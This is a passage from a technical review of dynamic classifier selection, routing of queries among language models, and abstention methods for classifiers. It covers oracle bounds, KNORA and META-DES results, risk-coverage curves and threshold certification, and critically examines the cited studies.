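Cruz, Cavalcanti and Ren tried to reduce the influence of stray examples. Their filter deletes every reference example that its own nearest neighbours misclassify. They then divide the distance between the query and each remaining example by that example's distance to the nearest example of another class. This makes examples near a class boundary, which are more likely to be strays, count as farther away. For instance, if two examples are both at distance 2 from the query, and their distances to the nearest example of another class are 4 and 1, their adjusted distances are 0.5 and 2.

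The filter raised Eliminate's accuracy on Banana from 88.83% to between 89.16% and 90.16%, depending on how many neighbours it used. The method can be very sensitive to that number. On a dataset of image segments, changing it moved accuracy from 63.88% to 88.74%. On Vehicle, the filter lowered accuracy from 81.19% to between 71.7% and 80.2%, perhaps because it deleted useful examples near the boundaries.

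*Analyzing different prototype selection techniques for dynamic classifier and ensemble selection* (Cruz, Sabourin and Cavalcanti, 2018) compares six ways of editing the reference set, using six dynamic selection methods on 30 datasets. The most successful removed examples whose class differed from that of most of their neighbours in a graph, about 20% of the set. It improved accuracy in 140 of the 180 combinations of selection method and dataset. Averaged over the selection methods, accuracy rose from 61.10% to 66.92% on Liver Disorders and from 77.13% to 80.87% on Sonar. These two rows of the results look plausible, but some others look miscopied. For example, accuracy on Phoneme jumps from 77.5% to 95.6%, the same figure as for another dataset.

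Two of the methods removed more than 96% of the examples on average and generally made selection worse. On Sonar they left as few as three examples, yet accuracy was 76.54% with one method and 79.33% with the other, compared with 77.13% for the full reference set. When only three examples remain, every query has the same neighbours, so a method like OLA rates the classifiers the same way each time. Choosing neighbours from the full set therefore seems to have been almost no better on Sonar than always using the same classifier.

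Cleaning can also make competence estimates too high. Suppose the filter deletes the difficult 20% of examples, and a classifier is right on half of those and 90% of the rest. Its true accuracy is 82%, but its accuracy on the cleaned set is 90%. This is mainly a problem for systems that abstain when estimated competence falls below a fixed level. The filter may also delete genuine members of a rare class when most of their neighbours belong to the common class.

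In *Enhancing dynamic ensemble selection*, Manastarla and Silva (2024) replace the reference set with a smaller set of representative examples and train a second classifier to do the selecting. They report higher accuracy than existing dynamic selection methods on 24 problems.

### Boxes around a classifier's errors

Davtalab and colleagues draw boxes around the reference examples that each classifier misclassifies, which avoids the need to choose K. If a misclassified example falls inside an existing box, or a box can grow to include it without exceeding a size limit, they use that box. Otherwise, they start a new one. They consider a classifier more competent the farther the query lies from its boxes. They call the boxes fuzzy hyperboxes because a box's influence fades outside its edges.

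Boxes drawn around errors gave an average accuracy of 81.89% on 30 datasets, compared with 81.43% for boxes drawn around correct answers. Davtalab and colleagues suggest that this is because errors cluster near class boundaries, where the choice of classifier matters most. But META-DES averaged 81.82% and Eliminate 81.68%, so the method is not clearly more accurate than these alternatives. On Sonar, the error boxes scored 79.62%, slightly less than META-DES. A classifier that is right on 80% of 52 reference examples makes only about ten errors, and drawing boxes around them adds no information about other parts of the input space.

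The main benefit is on large datasets, where about 4,000 boxes replaced 900,000 reference examples. But accuracy did not improve as the reference set grew, and on the sensor data it fell from 97.26% to 96.38%. The score is also unsuitable for deciding when to abstain, because a query far from all the data is also far from every recorded error, so it looks safe.

### Better representations

When neighbours are uninformative, changing the features may help more than changing the formula. If Sonar's 60 features could be compressed into five without losing what matters for the label, a neighbourhood of seven evenly spread examples would cover 67% of the range of each feature instead of 97%, which is still far from local. Learning such a compression also takes data, though a network trained on a related task can sometimes provide one without using any of the scarce labels.

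The units of measurement affect which examples count as neighbours. Suppose one reference patient differs from the query by 30 years of age and 5 units of cholesterol, and another by 2 years and 40 units. In raw units, the first patient is nearer. If ages span 50 years and cholesterol spans 300 units, dividing each difference by that feature's range makes the second patient much nearer.

de Amorim, Cavalcanti and Cruz (2022), in *The choice of scaling technique matters for classification performance*, tested five ways of rescaling features with 20 types of classifier, including dynamic selection methods, on 82 datasets. The gap between the best and worst rescaling was statistically significant in most cases, and a poor choice could be worse than no rescaling at all. The choice tended to matter more on datasets with a rare class, where there are also fewer labelled examples for checking whether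 it was a good one.

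## The perfect selector as a bound, and what real selectors recover

Most remedies for scarce labels change accuracy by only a few percentage points. To judge how much room for improvement is left, researchers compare a selection method with the perfect selector. Its accuracy is an upper limit for any method that picks one classifier from the pool:

accuracy of the perfect selector = (queries that at least one classifier gets right) / (all queries)

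The version in DESlib takes the true labels as an input to its prediction function, so it is useful only for comparisons.

The perfect selector's score can be close to 100% even when the pool is useless. Suppose ten classifiers each answer a two-class problem by an independent coin toss. The probability that all ten are wrong on a given query is 1/2^10, or about 0.1%, so the perfect selector is right 99.9% of the time. A real selector would be right 50% of the time, because nothing about the query shows which classifiers are right.

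With two classes, at least one classifier is right whenever they disagree, so the perfect selector fails only when every classifier gives the same wrong answer. A high score may therefore mean only that the classifiers often disagree. In the seven-neighbour example, C always answers 0 and D always answers 1, so those two alone would bring the perfect selector to 100%.

### How much of the gap the input can close

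A real selector knows the input but not the label. The best it could do is to choose the classifier with the highest competence on each query, so the two limits are:

best possible selector = average over queries of the highest competence in the pool

perfect selector = average over queries of the total probability of all labels that some classifier gives

The three classifiers from the first section give three different answers, with competences of 0.35, 0.30 and 0.20. On queries like that, a selector given these exact competences is right 35% of the time, while the perfect selector is right 85% of the time. No method can recover this 50-point difference from the input, however many labelled examples it has.

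Two pools with the same perfect-selector score can therefore differ greatly in the accuracy a real selector can reach. *A DEEP analysis of the META-DES framework for dynamic selection* (Cruz, Sabourin and Cavalcanti, 2015) describes two linear classifiers that always give opposite answers and are each right half the time. The data fall into four regions of a plane, and each classifier is right throughout two of them, so a selector that knows which region an input is in can always choose the right classifier. If a coin toss replaces the first classifier and the second still gives the opposite answer, each is still right half the time and the perfect selector still scores 100%, but a real selector scores only 50%.

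Their main example is the P2 problem, the artificial task described earlier. The best of five perceptrons is right 53.5% of the time, a majority vote of the five is right 50% of the time, and the perfect selector is right 99.5% of the time. Fixed curves separate the two classes and no labels are random, so a selector could in principle match the perfect selector using only the input. META-DES reached 95.5% in this experiment, 91% of the way from the best perceptron to the perfect selector.

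Local accuracy alone would have missed some of this. In one of Cruz and colleagues' worked examples, most of the query's seven neighbours belong to the other class. Three perceptrons each classify four neighbours correctly but get the query wrong. The two that get the query right each classify only three neighbours correctly, so OLA would choose a wrong one. META-DES chose correctly, partly because one of those two had a better record on examples with similar output profiles.

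Enlarging the pool from 5 perceptrons to as many as 100 made little difference, as expected, since the perfect selector already reaches 99.5% with five. The size of the reference set mattered more. A single support vector machine reached 93%, so it also closed most of the gap without any selection.

### A right answer that the neighbours do not reveal

Even when the pool certainly contains a correct classifier, methods that rely on neighbours may not find it. Souza, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2017), in *On the characterization of the oracle for dynamic classifier selection*, first reported this, and they tested it on 20 datasets in a later paper, *Online local pool generation for dynamic classifier selection* (2018). They built each pool as follows:

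1. Find the centre of each class among the training examples.
2. Draw a straight boundary halfway between the two centres that are farthest apart.
3. Set aside every example that this boundary classifies correctly.
4. Repeat with the remaining examples until none are left.

For every training example, at least one classifier is then right, so the perfect selector scores 100% on the training set. Souza and colleagues measured how often each selection method picked the classifier that the procedure had matched to the training example. The average was 80.5% for OLA, 81.9% for LCA and 80.6% for multiple classifier behaviour (MCB). These figures may slightly understate how often the methods picked a correct classifier, since another classifier in the pool may also be right on the same example.

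The way the pool is built may explain this. Later classifiers are added to correctly classify examples that earlier ones got wrong. If such an example lies among members of another class, the classifier added for it probably gets most of the example's neighbours wrong. Its local accuracy is then low, so OLA selects a classifier that is right on the neighbours and wrong on the example. Selecting by local accuracy is usually sensible, but the perfect selector picks a classifier that is right on the example, whatever its local accuracy.

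The errors clustered where classes overlap. For examples that OLA got wrong, on average 47% of the neighbours had a different label, compared with 14% for those it got right. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because OLA and the hardness measure use the same kind of neighbourhood. Selection can still be worthwhile there, since Cruz and colleagues found that the best selectors beat a nearest-neighbour vote on hard inputs.

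Souza and colleagues then built new classifiers around each query whose region showed signs of overlap, and classified the other queries by a vote of their neighbours. With equal numbers of neighbours from each class, the rate of correct choices on training examples rose to about 86% for all three methods. Accuracy on new examples improved much less. With OLA, it rose from 77.9% to 78.6%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. When they balanced the classes only on two-class datasets, it reached 80.0%, which was significant.

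### The record up to 2014

Britto and colleagues pooled the results of published experiments and counted how often dynamic selection was more accurate than its main alternatives:

| Compared with | Wins | Ties | Losses | Reported share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single best classifier | 467 | 45 | 273 | 59% |
| Combination of the whole pool | 403 | 23 | 308 | 56% |
| Static selection | 84 | 0 | 39 | 68% |

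The counts in the second row actually give 55%. All three advantages passed a sign test, a test of whether one side wins more often than chance would explain. But the test assumes that the comparisons are independent, and many of them reused the same datasets and pools.

The counts also include many results from the papers that introduced each method. In one such paper, the proposed method, DES-CS, beat the single best classifier in 39 of 44 comparisons, while OLA won 17 and lost 27. Researchers may tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, and they are less likely to publish a method that loses.

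Britto and colleagues found enough comparable experiments on 12 datasets to test each dataset separately. Dynamic selection had the best average rank on all 12. It was significantly better than the single best classifier on four and significantly better than the whole pool on five others, but it was not significantly better than both on any dataset. With about ten experiments per dataset, the tests could detect only large differences. Still, they give little clear evidence for using dynamic selection when a developer already knows whether the single best classifier or the whole pool works better.

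### Choosing among five predictors of course dropout

Win counts don't show how much of the gap a selector recovers. A more direct measure is:

share recovered = (selector − best single classifier) / (perfect selector − best single classifier)

In a recent test, this share was negative. *When Offline Selectors Cannot Beat the Best Single Model* (Crosse, Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba and colleagues, 2026) used two weeks of click records from an introductory computer science course to predict whether a student would be active at all in the next two weeks. The pool contained five models, including logistic regression, a random forest and a combination of several models. Each of the five runs used 800 cases for training and 200 for testing.

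| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Perfect selector | 0.825 |
| Best single model, chosen in hindsight | 0.762 |
| Selector based on 10 nearest neighbours | 0.747 |
| Selectors using neural networks and reinforcement learning | 0.743 to 0.753 |

The selectors learned from cases labelled with the "best" model, meaning the one that gave the true outcome the highest probability. Similar cases had different best models 61% of the time. This figure overstates the disagreement that matters, because at least two models were right on 78% of the cases, so the best one often led by a small margin that made no difference to the answer. Giving a selector 28 measures of the student's behaviour as well as the five models' probabilities made little difference to its performance. Similar cases also agreed no more often on the best model when there were ten times as many training cases.

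Crosse and colleagues conclude that the selector needs different inputs or new data, not a better learning algorithm. The two-class argument supports this. When the five models disagree about a student, some predict dropout and others don't, so choosing a correct model means predicting whether the student will drop out. The selector has to do this from the same click records the five models used. It can gain if different models are reliable for different kinds of student, but not if the outcome depends on an illness or a new job that leaves no trace in the clicks. The perfect selector gets those cases right too, whenever the models disagree.

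The paper's title is somewhat stronger than its evidence, however. "Best single model" means the model with the highest accuracy on the test cases, which nobody could identify beforehand. In a larger run with 8,000 training cases and 2,000 test cases, the best selector matched that model's accuracy of 0.753 and beat the 0.744 scored by the model that had looked best on the training data. Crosse and colleagues call this lead suggestive. It is small, but it comes from the comparison a developer would face.

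### Nearest neighbours as a router for language models

A company that offers several language models may want to send each question to the one most likely to answer it well, or to the cheapest one that is good enough. Systems that make this choice are called routers. The simplest is local accuracy under another name:

1. Collect past queries for which it is known which models answered correctly.
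2. Convert each query into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. When a new query arrives, find the K past queries with the closest embeddings.
4. Compute each model's share of correct answers on those K queries.
5. Send the new query to the model with the highest share, possibly after subtracting a penalty for cost.

Unlike OLA, a router runs only the model it chooses, not the whole pool.

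Li (2025), in *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing*, compared this method with more complex routers. Li varied the penalty for cost, plotted the quality each router achieved at each level of spending, and measured the area under the resulting curve, scaled so that the maximum is 100. The text queries came from four benchmarks and the queries with images from five datasets. Li tested most of them with several pools of models, which gave ten combinations of queries and pool for each type. The averages over these combinations were:

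| Router | Text | Images and text |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect selector | 64.91 | 85.69 |
| Linear model | 53.14 | 71.68 |
| Neural network with learned model descriptions | 52.88 | 71.19 |
| Nearest neighbours, K = 100 | 52.68 | 72.12 |
| Graph neural network, K = 100 | 51.82 | 71.75 |
| Plain neural network | 51.71 | 68.11 |
| Attention network, K = 100 | 50.18 | 71.46 |
| Nearest neighbours, K = 10 | 49.23 | 70.62 |
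| Random choice | 40.35 | 56.25 |

Nearest neighbours had the highest average on image queries and came within half a point of the best on text. They were also about 13 times faster than the graph and attention networks. The linear model did equally well overall, so the result favours simple routers in general more than nearest neighbours in particular. Neighbourhood size mattered a great deal. With one pool of models on one text benchmark, ten neighbours scored 39.67, below the 41.98 of random choice, while a hundred scored 56.18. Li also found that the performance of nearest neighbours dropped the least when queries came from a different dataset. *Multi-stage Dynamic Selection for Cross-Project Defect Prediction* (Avelino, Junior and colleagues, 2026) reports gains from dynamic selection on software projects unlike those in the training data.

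Li attributes the success of neighbours to locality, meaning that a model does about equally well on queries with similar embeddings. On two benchmarks, the models' scores were more similar on queries that were closer together, with correlations of −0.82 and −0.88 between distance and agreement. These figures seem to come from averages over groups of query pairs, so individual pairs probably vary much more.

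Li adds a theorem that the number of examples nearest neighbours need grows as (1/δ)^d, where δ is how close the neighbours must be and d is the number of directions in which queries actually vary. Li estimates d at between 2 and 28, far below the 768 numbers in each text embedding. But halving δ requires four times as many examples if d is 2 and about 270 million times as many if d is 28, so the theorem could explain the result at the lower end of that range but not at the upper end.

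### The routing plateau

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, offer a less flattering explanation, which is that the complex routers have learned hardly anything beyond what neighbours already show. They compared 21 routers on five benchmarks, using six embedding methods and the same division of the data for every router. Besides accuracy, they measured concordance. For each query, they took every pair of models of which one answered correctly and the other did not:

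concordance = (pairs in which the router scores the correct model higher) / (all such pairs)

Ties count as half, and guessing gives 0.5.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, nearest neighbours | Accuracy, best router | Concordance, nearest neighbours | Concordance, 11 other routers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench | 80.39% | 80.39% | 0.768 | 0.762–0.772 |
| CARROT/SPROUT | 86.78% | 86.85% | 0.805 | 0.794–0.804 |
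| R2-Bench | 82.08% | 82.12% | 0.887 | 0.874–0.887 |
| Nine-by-30k | 68.36% | 68.38% | 0.665 | 0.637–0.667 |
| EmbedLLM | 67.16% | 67.51% | 0.680 | 0.676–0.686 |

No trained router beat nearest neighbours by more than 0.006 in concordance. Across the benchmarks, the perfect selector was 10.6 to 29.4 percentage points more accurate than the best router configuration on each.

Some pairs of leading routers chose different models on as many as 70% of the queries, yet the leading routers typically differed in accuracy by about half a percentage point or less. Relative to another, a router gained on some queries and lost on nearly as many. The routers all strongly preferred the models that are best on average, and this preference hardly changed on hard queries, which only a few models answered correctly (at most three in a pool of nine). Hard queries made up 9% to 43% of the queries, depending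 on the benchmark, but accounted for 53% to 81% of the gap.

Lu and colleagues conclude that routers learn which models are good in general, not which are good on a particular query. The evidence from hard queries is weaker than it looks, because "hard" is defined by the outcome. Hard queries include those on which usually reliable models happened to fail, so even a router that knew every model's exact competence would do worse on them. The concordance figures support the same conclusion without this problem.

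Some of the gap might be luck, as with the ten coins. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, and the perfect selector benefits from every lucky answer. To check, Lu and colleagues asked for ten answers per question on Nine-by-30k and counted a model as correct if most of its answers were. The perfect selector's accuracy only fell from 82.7% to 81.7%, and about 93% of the gap remained.

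This rules out luck that varies from one attempt to the next, but a model can also make the same lucky guess every time. Suppose nine models don't know the answer to a question with four options, and each always picks the same option for reasons unrelated to the truth. If their choices are independent, at least one is right 92% of the time, and asking each model ten times would not expose the guess. How much of the remaining gap comes from such guesses is unknown, and no router could recover that part from the question.

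A lack of training data was not the main problem either. Lu and colleagues raised the number of training queries from 23,027 to 302,371, used a larger embedding model and trained it together with the router. The average accuracy of eight routers rose by 1.24 percentage points to 69.4%, still 13 points below the perfect selector. Nearest neighbours gained 0.49 points from the larger dataset and embedding model alone, and matched the eight routers' average. Concordance improved from at most 0.667 to an average of 0.680, so the trained routers had learned more about individual queries, but this improvement rarely changed which model they ranked first.

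A different notion of similarity might help more. *VDAR-Router* (Tang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) has a language model describe what each query demands, such as reasoning, coding or factual knowledge, and then looks for past queries with similar descriptions. Two differently worded sums can then be neighbours, while requests for a simple web page and a complex site need not be. On RouterBench, the router was right on 75.0% of queries at 57% of the cost of always using the largest model, which was right on 77.2%, so it saved money but recovered none of the gap in accuracy. Tang and colleagues also report a large advantage over nearest neighbours on ordinary embeddings, but their baseline seems unusually weak. It was right on only 43.6% of queries, whereas Lu and colleagues got 80.4% from nearest neighbours on RouterBench, though the two tests differ in their samples and in how they weigh cost.

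All these routers, like the activation-based predictors described earlier, must predict whether a model will succeed before it attempts an answer. Lu and colleagues suggest adding evidence from an attempt, such as the beginning of a model's answer or its confidence after a first try. An attempt can reveal a difficulty that the wording of the question does not, but it takes extra computation, which routers are meant to save. It also cannot help when every model in the pool fails, as all nine did on about 17% of the Nine-by-30k queries.

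## From a competence estimate to abstention

The system should abstain when every classifier in the pool is wrong. It can't observe that they are wrong, so it has to decide from an estimate of competence, and it needs a rule for when that estimate is too low.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1, and abstaining costs c. A classifier with competence p on the query is wrong with probability 1 − p, so answering costs 1 − p on average. Answering is the cheaper choice if this is no more than c:

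answer if p ≥ 1 − c, otherwise abstain

This is Chow's rule. In *Learning to Abstain from Binary Prediction*, Balsubramani (2016) describes c as the largest tolerable error probability. If a wrong diagnosis costs a clinic 2,000 euros on average and a further test costs 100, then c is 0.05, and the classifier needs a competence of at least 0.95 to predict rather than abstain.

The rule assumes all wrong answers are equally bad. Suppose missing a tumour carries a penalty of 1, a false alarm 0.1, and abstaining 0.02. The answer "clear" then needs a competence of 0.98, but "suspicious" needs only 0.8. The penalty for abstaining can also vary between queries, for example if no doctor is available at night.

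Chow's rule compares the estimate with a fixed threshold, 1 − c, so the estimate has to be a calibrated probability, at least near that threshold. Other systems have a fixed coverage instead, and only the order of the estimates matters. For example, if a clinic's doctors can review 10% of cases, the classifier has to answer the other 90%. Squaring every estimate would turn 0.9 into 0.81 and make Chow's rule abstain too often, but the same 90% of cases would still rank highest.

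Setting a threshold for a fixed coverage doesn't require labels. For 90% coverage, the developer runs the system on a sample of ordinary queries and sets the threshold so that 10% of the scores fall below it. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) calls this step coverage calibration. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) gives the chance error in coverage as roughly the square root of coverage × (1 − coverage) / (number of queries), which is three percentage points for 100 queries and a 90% target.

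Calibration puts the threshold in the right place, but the benefit of abstaining depends on how well the estimate ranks right answers above wrong ones. Take the calibrated classifier from the first section, which is right on 80% of queries and always reports 0.8, and suppose that c is 0.1. Chow's rule correctly abstains on every query, for an average loss of 0.1, compared with 0.2 for answering every query. An estimate that perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones would reduce the average loss to 0.02, because the classifier would abstain only on the 20% of queries it gets wrong.

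### The risk–coverage curve

Lowering the threshold step by step raises coverage, the share of queries answered. Plotting selective risk, the error rate on those queries, at each step gives the risk–coverage curve. Here is the calculation for ten queries, from the highest score to the lowest:

| Queries answered | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
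| Latest answer | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | right | wrong | right |
| Selective risk | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 20% | 17% | 14% | 13% | 22% | 20% |

The area under the curve is the average of the bottom row, 13%. It would be 3% if both errors were ranked last, and would average 20% if the order were random. Risk falls between the fourth query and the eighth because one wrong answer has a higher score than four right ones. Over that stretch, answering more queries makes the answers more reliable on average.

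The area also depends on how accurate the classifier is. A classifier that is right 99% of the time has an area of about 1% even if its scores are random. Researchers therefore often subtract the area that a perfect ordering would give, which leaves an excess area of 10 percentage points in the example. Early errors also affect the area heavily, because they occur when few queries have been answered. Rabanser and Papernot mention a 2024 measure by Traub and colleagues that reduces this effect by accounting for coverage at each step.

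Fixing the penalty for each abstention and fixing the coverage are two ways of choosing a point on the same curve of errors against abstentions. Balsubramani proved that, for a system that combines several classifiers, the best achievable curve is the same whether the system faces a penalty for each abstention or a limit on their number.

### Turning selection methods into abstention scores

Dynamic selection methods already compute numbers that could serve as abstention scores. The evidence for using them this way is mostly indirect, because Ko and Cruz and colleagues tested KNORA on tasks that required an answer to every query. The claims below are therefore inferred from the formulas, except where a result is cited. The table uses the seven-neighbour example, and its last column assumes a pool of 100 classifiers and two classes.

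| Score | Answer | Value in the example | Possible values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local accuracy of the chosen classifier | 0 | 6/7 | 8 |
| Neighbours left when KNORA-Eliminate stops | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Vote margin of KNORA-Union | 0 | 2/28 | 701 |
| Average similarity of the three closest output profiles | 0 | 1 | 301 |

**Local accuracy** with seven equally weighted neighbours has only eight levels, which causes problems with either kind of threshold. Under Chow's rule, every c below 1/7 leads to the same decisions, because the classifier must be right on all seven neighbours to pass. A system that treats an error as 100 times as bad as abstaining therefore makes the same decisions as one that treats it as eight times as bad. Being right on all seven is also far too little evidence to show a competence of 0.99.

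Few levels also mean few possible coverages. Suppose the best local record in the pool is seven out of seven on 70% of queries and six out of seven on another 20%. The system can answer 70% or 90% of queries, but no threshold gives 80%. *CHASE* (2026), a method for abstaining on ambiguous sequences of measurements, uses the threshold whose coverage is nearest the target. Rabanser and Papernot suggest breaking ties by adding tiny random numbers to the scores. This gives the desired coverage but doesn't reduce the risk. If the system is wrong on 8% of the queries with perfect records, it will also be wrong on about 8% of a random half of them. Weighting the neighbours by distance, or including the classifier's overall accuracy, breaks ties with information that might be relevant.

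The number of neighbours left when **KNORA-Eliminate** stops is a natural score. A system could at least abstain when none are left, instead of using a fallback rule. But the number measures how well the selected classifiers did on nearby examples, and they may still disagree about the query. For example, 76 classifiers that are each right on all seven neighbours could split 39 to 37 on the query.

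Balsubramani (2015), in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*, reviews a stricter relative of this method. It discards every classifier that has been wrong on any labelled example so far and answers only if all the remaining ones agree. When it abstains, it learns the true label and discards more classifiers. If one classifier in the pool is always right, the method never makes a mistake, and with 1,000 classifiers it abstains at most 999 times. A version that answers when nearly all the remaining classifiers agree needs far fewer abstentions. With N classifiers and k permitted mistakes, the limit is

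abstentions ≤ (k + 1) × N^(1/(k+1))

For 1,000 classifiers, the limit is 63 abstentions with one mistake and 30 with two. These limits don't apply to KNORA, because real pools rarely contain a classifier that is always right. But they suggest letting KNORA-Eliminate abstain when the selected classifiers disagree, instead of taking their majority answer.

**KNORA-Union** gives each classifier one vote per correctly labelled neighbour. The algorithm printed in *On dynamic ensemble selection and data preprocessing for multi-class imbalance learning* returns these counts along with the selected classifiers, so the margin costs almost nothing to compute:

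margin = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / (number of classifiers × K)

In the example this is (10 − 8)/28, or 0.07. Dividing by the number of votes cast would be misleading. If all four classifiers agreed on the query but each was right on only one neighbour, the vote would be four to nil and dividing by votes cast would give 1, while the formula gives 0.14.

Balsubramani provides some theory for abstaining when the margin is small. Labelled data limit each classifier's overall error rate, and an imaginary opponent chooses the true labels of the queries within those limits. The best strategy against this opponent is a weighted vote in which each classifier adds its weight to the total for one class and subtracts it for the other. The system answers if the total is at least 1 in either direction. Below that, it sometimes abstains, for example 70% of the time at a total of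 0.3. Unlabelled queries help set the weights because they show how often the classifiers agree. The method uses each classifier's overall error rate, so it would miss a classifier that is unreliable only near the query.

**Similarity to known output profiles** measures how much evidence there is for estimating competence, but not the competence itself. In the example, the three closest profiles match the query exactly, yet the estimated competence of the answer 0 is only 2/3. A system could use both numbers and abstain if the profiles are too dissimilar or their labels too mixed.

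Only local accuracy and this label share are estimates of a probability. To use the other scores in Chow's rule, a developer would have to measure on labelled examples how often the system is right at each score. A single threshold may also not suit every region. If estimates are 0.1 too high in one region and 0.1 too low in another, a target of 0.85 requires thresholds of 0.95 and 0.75. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, traces the use of several thresholds when probability estimates are faulty to a proposal by Fumera, Roli and Giacinto in 2000. Fischer, Hammer and Wersing (2015) tested local thresholds on classifiers that assign each input to its closest stored prototype, setting a separate threshold around each prototype, and found that this helped simple models in particular. But each extra threshold needs labelled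 examples from its own region, so local thresholds face the same shortage of examples that makes local accuracy unreliable.

### Certifying a threshold

A developer can check a threshold without trusting the score at all. The procedure is:

1. Fix the whole system, including the threshold.
2. Run it on labelled examples that played no part in training, in estimating competence, or in choosing the threshold.
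3. Count the examples it answers and the errors among them.
4. Calculate the highest selective risk that is consistent with those counts.

If the true selective risk were 5%, the chance of seeing no errors in n answers would be 0.95^n. This chance falls below 5% at n = 59, so 59 answers without an error show with 95% confidence that selective risk is below 5%. With one error the developer needs 93 answers, and with two errors 124. To show with the same confidence that the risk is below 1%, the developer needs 299 answers without an error.

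These numbers count only the examples that the system answers, so at 50% coverage, 59 answers require about 118 labelled examples. Testing ten thresholds on the same examples and keeping one that passes requires a correction, since one of them may pass by luck. Dividing the 5% chance of a false pass equally among the ten raises the requirement from 59 answers to 104. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) describes earlier work by Geifman and El-Yaniv that gives trained neural networks a guarantee of this kind. It also describes conformal methods that use held-out data to control the accuracy of any model's accepted answers.

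The certificate works for any score, though with a poor score the system has to abstain more often to pass. But the certificate only covers the average over answered queries, so a system that is always wrong for a particular 4% of patients can still meet the 5% limit. Guaranteeing a risk below 5% for each query is subject to the limits that Barber and colleagues proved. The certificate also requires future queries to come from the same population as the test examples.

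### How much abstention could gain

A certificate shows whether a system is good enough, but not whether a better score would let it answer more queries at the same risk. Rabanser and Papernot compare systems with a perfect order, in which every right answer ranks above every wrong one. For a classifier with accuracy a, the best possible accuracy on the answered queries is:

- 100% if coverage is at most a
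- a / coverage if coverage is higher

A classifier that is right on 80% of queries and has to answer 90% of them can abstain on at most half of its errors, so its accuracy on the answered queries is at most 0.8/0.9, or 88.9%. Rabanser and Papernot call the shortfall from this limit the selective classification gap.

A perfect order, like the perfect selector, benefits from luck that no real score can predict. Suppose a classifier's competence is 0.95 on one half of the queries and 0.65 on the other, so its overall accuracy is 80%. At 50% coverage, a perfect order reaches 100% accuracy, but a score that ranked queries exactly by competence would reach only 95%. A real score reaches 89% if a fifth of the queries it accepts come from the harder half. Better ranking can recover six points of the 11-point gap between 89% and 100%. The other five remain partly because the labels are unpredictable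 and partly because the classifier doesn't always give the most probable label.

Rabanser and Papernot list five sources of the gap: unpredictable labels, a classifier too limited to give the most probable label, bad ranking, chance variation in a finite test set, and a remainder that includes imperfect training and changes in the inputs. They prove that the gap is at most the sum of the five and call this an error budget.

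The list of sources is more useful than the proof. The formula printed for the second source appears to be wrong, since in a two-class task it gives zero whenever the classifier answers 1, however improbable that label is. Once the formula is corrected, the first two terms, averaged over the answered queries as in the paper, add up to the selective risk, which alone is always at least as large as the gap. The sum therefore can't show how much each source contributes.

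The experiments still give useful evidence because they vary the sources separately. Larger networks came closer to the limit on images in a hundred classes (CIFAR-100) and on photographs of 196 types of car. Noisier labels moved the curve farther from the limit on artificial data and on images whose labels people disagreed about.

Rabanser and Papernot also tested two versions of Google's language model Gemma 3 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. The excess area was 0.107 for the version with 4 billion parameters and 0.082 for the one with 12 billion. For the smaller version, it was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest. They attribute this difference to unpredictable labels, but they sorted the questions by how well people and language models agreed, so the noisiest quarter may just be the hardest. If those questions each have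 one right answer, errors on them are due to the model's limits rather than unpredictable labels.

### Why rescaling confidence rarely helps

Calibration that rescales confidence without reordering the queries doesn't change the gap at any given coverage. Histogram binning can widen the gap because it gives all the scores in a range the same value, which erases their order.

Temperature scaling can slightly change the order of inputs ranked by confidence. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with class scores of −2, −3 and −3 for one input and 0, −0.1 and −3 for another. Before scaling, the first input has higher confidence (0.576 against 0.512). Dividing the scores by a temperature of 3 reverses the order (0.411 against 0.428). This happens because a higher temperature gives lower-scoring classes more weight, and the first input has two classes tied for second place, while the second input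 has only one class close to the top.

On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling improved calibration for all three networks tested but left the gap about the same. Averaging five separately trained networks narrowed the gap the most, since averaging can change an input's rank. Rabanser and Papernot argue that temperature scaling changes the ranking of very few inputs. This may not hold in general, because temperature scaling clearly improved the ranking on the letters data in tests by Xiong and colleagues.

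A developer can test whether the ranking has room for improvement by training a second network to predict the first one's errors. If it predicts them better than confidence does, the inputs contain information about errors that confidence doesn't capture. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, the second network barely improved during training. On CIFAR-100, it did much better than plain and temperature-scaled confidence but only slightly better than the average of five networks. This also suggests that a competence predictor like the one in META-DES is worth training when another model can predict errors that the classifier's own confidence misses.

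### Training the rejector with the classifier

Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri argued in 2016 that confidence thresholds are generally suboptimal unless the classifier is the Bayes classifier, which always gives the most probable label. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) recount this argument in *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention*.

Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the true label is 1 between 4 and 8 and 0 elsewhere. A classifier that can split the range only once does best by answering 1 for everything above 4, which is wrong for the 20% of inputs above 8. If its confidence grows with distance from the split, those inputs get the highest confidence. A system that answers only the most confident fifth of inputs would then get every one wrong. A separate rejector that abstains above 8 would remove every error at 80% coverage.

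Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri proposed training the classifier and the rejector together. This lets the rejector use something other than confidence, and it can also improve the classifier. For example, a linear classifier can closely follow one part of a curved boundary if the rejector rejects inputs near the rest. In their experiments, the resulting algorithms did better than confidence thresholds.

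A later approach, which Mozannar and Sontag introduced in 2020, adds "abstain" to the classes. The cost that the system should minimise is 1 for a wrong answer and c for abstaining, but this is too hard to minimise directly, so training uses a substitute:

training loss = loss for the true label + (1 − c) × loss for "abstain"

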